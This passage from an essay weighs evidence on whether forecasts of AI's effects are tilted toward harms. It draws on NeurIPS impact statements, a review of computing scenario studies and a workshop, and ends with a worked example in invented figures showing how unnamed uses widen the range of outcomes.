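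A forecaster in 1995 could have named extortion by computer, which had already happened, but would have struggled to see why it would become so profitable. All four purely harmful uses in the earlier table of AI scenarios are also things people did before ChatGPT. If criminals are as inventive as everyone else, those scenarios leave out harmful uses for the same reason they leave out useful ones. Some harms, such as those to New York's taxi drivers, also come from businesses that forecasters did not imagine.

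### What AI researchers wrote about their own work

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2022) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. This evidence is unusual because it covers everyone who had a paper accepted, not only those who like to write about the future.

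The researchers listed synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and counted how often each kind appeared. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Ninety per cent of statements had at least one positive word, and 80 per cent had at least one negative word. Synonyms for "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms for "limitation".

Ashurst and colleagues warn that the count is a "crude proxy". If an author writes that a method could be used in hospitals, most readers will take this as a benefit, but the sentence may contain no word on the positive list. The difference is also modest, since positive words make up about 56 per cent of the positive and negative words combined.

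A closer reading supports the same conclusion. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analyzed 300 of the statements by hand. Some listed only benefits, and a few said outright that the work could do no harm. Others were nearly all about benefits, with a brief warning near the end, for example that any method of this kind might have military uses.

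The same sample is some evidence against the idea that people think first of lost jobs. Only 19 of the 300 statements, or 6 per cent, discussed effects on work, and some of those were about people becoming more productive. Bias came up in 72 and privacy in 58. The statements were about single algorithms, whose effect on employment may be too remote to mention, but their writers evidently did not find displaced workers the easiest harm to picture.

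Ashurst and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lean toward benefits. Researchers may prefer to mention small risks, or risks that do not threaten their own employers, and 39 per cent of the papers had at least one author from industry. Research funders often ask applicants for a statement of benefits, so some authors may have written about benefits out of habit. Most also wrote quickly; in a small survey that the paper cites, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the task.

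These authors were promoters in a small way, since each was describing work they wanted others to admire. Their statements are good evidence about how inventors describe their own inventions, but much weaker evidence about professional scenario writers, who usually have no algorithm of their own to defend.

### When the conference changed the question

A year later, NeurIPS replaced the required separate statement with a checklist, as *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained. The checklist asked whether authors had discussed the potential negative effects of their work but did not ask about positive ones. The organisers told reviewers to reward authors for being frank about harms.

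In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found a discussion of social effects in 768 papers, about a third of the total. They read 231 of these closely and found that 84 (36 per cent) discussed benefits, though nobody had asked for any.

In 2020, 90 per cent of statements contained a positive word. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the question made a considerable difference. But by 2021 the discussion had also become optional and counted toward the page limit, so the authors who wrote one may have been those most worried about harm.

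The guidelines asked authors to suggest ways of reducing any harm they identified, but only 26 of the 231 new statements proposed one, and another five described one that the authors had already put in place. Liu and colleagues also found that the same few harms kept coming up, such as fake videos, false news and surveillance. An AI scenario compiled from these statements would therefore be bleak, covering a few familiar harms, mostly without remedies.

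NeurIPS still asks only about negative effects. NeurIPS (2025) told authors to consider them, though not necessarily in a separate section, and the 2026 checklist guidelines also mention only negative effects. The guidelines make an exception for general methods. Someone who improves a program for generating images should mention fake videos, but someone who finds a better way to train all neural networks need not. This is fair to researchers, who could otherwise be answerable for almost anything, but it means that the inventions with the most later uses, good or bad, receive the least discussion of those uses.

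On this third view, a tilt comes mainly from the writer's purpose and the question asked. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) show some of the range of purposes in *Scenarios in Computing Research*. They searched a large library of computer-science papers for studies from the previous ten years that used stories about the future to explore new technologies. They found 59 and sorted them by main aim.

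| Main aim | Studies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning what users and other affected people need or value | 22 | 37% |
| Helping marginalised groups imagine the technology they want | 12 | 20% |
| Prompting thought about ethics | 10 | 17% |
| Anticipating threats | 10 | 17% |
| Exploring reactions to a new device or service | 5 | 8% |

Only 10 of the 59 studies mainly aimed to identify threats. Most of the rest asked people what they wanted, valued or worried about, so the method does not require disaster scenarios. But the threat studies followed the technology trends of their time, with three on virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023 and four on AI in 2024. Someone who read only the threat studies would get a much darker picture of computing than someone who read the other 49.

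The review sorts studies by aim and does not count the harms and benefits in each story, so it does not show whether the 59 studies as a group lean toward harms or benefits. A study of what elderly people want from a voice assistant, for example, may be full of their fears. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier scholar's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their writers try to be neutral.

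A workshop in Berlin shows how quickly a prompt can change the futures people imagine. *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes how the organisers asked one group to write a dystopian future of AI, another a utopian one and a third something in between. Hermann, who guided the utopian group, had found in earlier workshops that hopeful futures tended to be clichés, such as flying cars. This time, five people took an hour to work out a day in the life of a teenager named Kai, with AI mostly in the background. One participant said he had never thought so positively about the future before.

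This is one small group, described by the person who led it, but its experience suggests that the students in Budapest might have done better with an hour, other people to work with and a guide. Asking for a utopia made the scenario more positive but produced few new uses. The group imagined AI making health care fairer and more efficient, leaving teachers more time for discussion, and helping people deal with public offices.

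Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described AI's possible benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and explained why he and his company had talked mostly about risks until then. He thought markets would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's actions would have more effect on the risks. He also did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own product. Someone who reasons this way will write more about harm than benefit even if they expect more benefit than harm.

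The British scenarios leave out new government action so that officials can test their own policies against them. Regulation is one of a society's main defences, so the scenarios are bound to look darker than a forecast would. That doesn't make them wrong, but an official who reads them as a forecast will think the country is less able to cope than it is.

### Unnamed uses of unknown sign

Even if a forecaster doesn't know whether the missing uses are good or bad, they make a difference to the forecast, but they don't justify making it gloomier to be safe. An example with invented figures can show this.

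The forecaster lists the uses of AI in one country and estimates that they will bring £16 billion a year in benefits and £6 billion in harms, for a net benefit of £10 billion. Four important uses are missing from the list. Each is equally likely to add or subtract £5 billion, independently of the others.

| Unnamed uses that turn out well | Chance | Effect of the unnamed uses | Total including the named uses |
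| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 16 | −£20 billion | −£10 billion |
| One | 4 in 16 | −£10 billion | £0 |
| Two | 6 in 16 | £0 | £10 billion |
| Three | 4 in 16 | +£10 billion | £20 billion |
| All four | 1 in 16 | +£20 billion | £30 billion |

The average is still £10 billion, but the total can now be anything from a loss of £10 billion to a gain of £30 billion. The forecaster who ignored the unnamed uses got the average right but gave far too narrow a range. The standard deviation, a common measure of this spread, is 5√*n* billion pounds for *n* independent uses of this kind, or £10 billion for four uses and £20 billion for sixteen.

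The spread grows much faster if the uses turn out well or badly together. If all four depend on whether people can keep AI systems under control, there is a 50 per cent chance of gaining £30 billion and a 50 per cent chance of losing £10 billion. The average stays the same, but the chance of an overall loss rises from 6 per cent to 50 per cent. The new uses of aspirin probably did not depend on one another in this way, but the uses of AI might if most of them rely on the same few models.

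The centre would move only if good and bad surprises differed in number or size. If each unnamed use had a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, it would add £1 billion on average, and the centre would rise to £14 billion. With a 40 per cent chance, the centre would fall to £6 billion. If the chances stayed even but a good use was worth £8 billion and a bad one still cost £5 billion, the centre would rise to £16 billion.

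A small chance of disaster can outweigh all of this. A 1 per cent chance of some further use that costs £1,000 billion would lower the average by £10 billion, to zero, although in 99 cases out of 100 the country would still have one of the results in the table. Much of the disagreement over whether AI scenarios are too pessimistic is about how likely such a disaster is. Historical lists of missed uses are little help in estimating that probability, because the records come from societies that survived the technologies.

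Defences move the centre differently, by changing the harms the forecaster has already listed. An invention that halves the £6 billion of named harms raises the centre by £3 billion, and one that doubles them lowers it by £6 billion. Cryptocurrency may have at least doubled the harm from computer extortion. Anyone who says that leaving out defences makes scenarios too dark is therefore assuming that future inventions will help defenders more than attackers, as spam filters did but ransomware did not.

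One general reason to expect the centre to rise a little is that people tend to drop uses that hurt them and keep uses that help. Suppose half the harmful uses in the example disappear before they do any damage. Each unnamed use then has a 50 per cent chance of adding £5 billion and a 25 per cent chance of costing £5 billion, so it adds £1.25 billion on average. Together, the four unnamed uses raise the centre to £15 billion.

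But this works only if the people who are harmed notice the harm, can tell where it comes from and can stop it. People notice an inbox full of junk the same morning. The paper that identified the danger of CFCs came 44 years after Midgley's demonstration, and the danger extended beyond the people who bought spray cans. The even odds in the example are also a guess. Nobody appears to have estimated the worth of each missed use of electricity, computers or telephones, so there is no historical figure to replace them.
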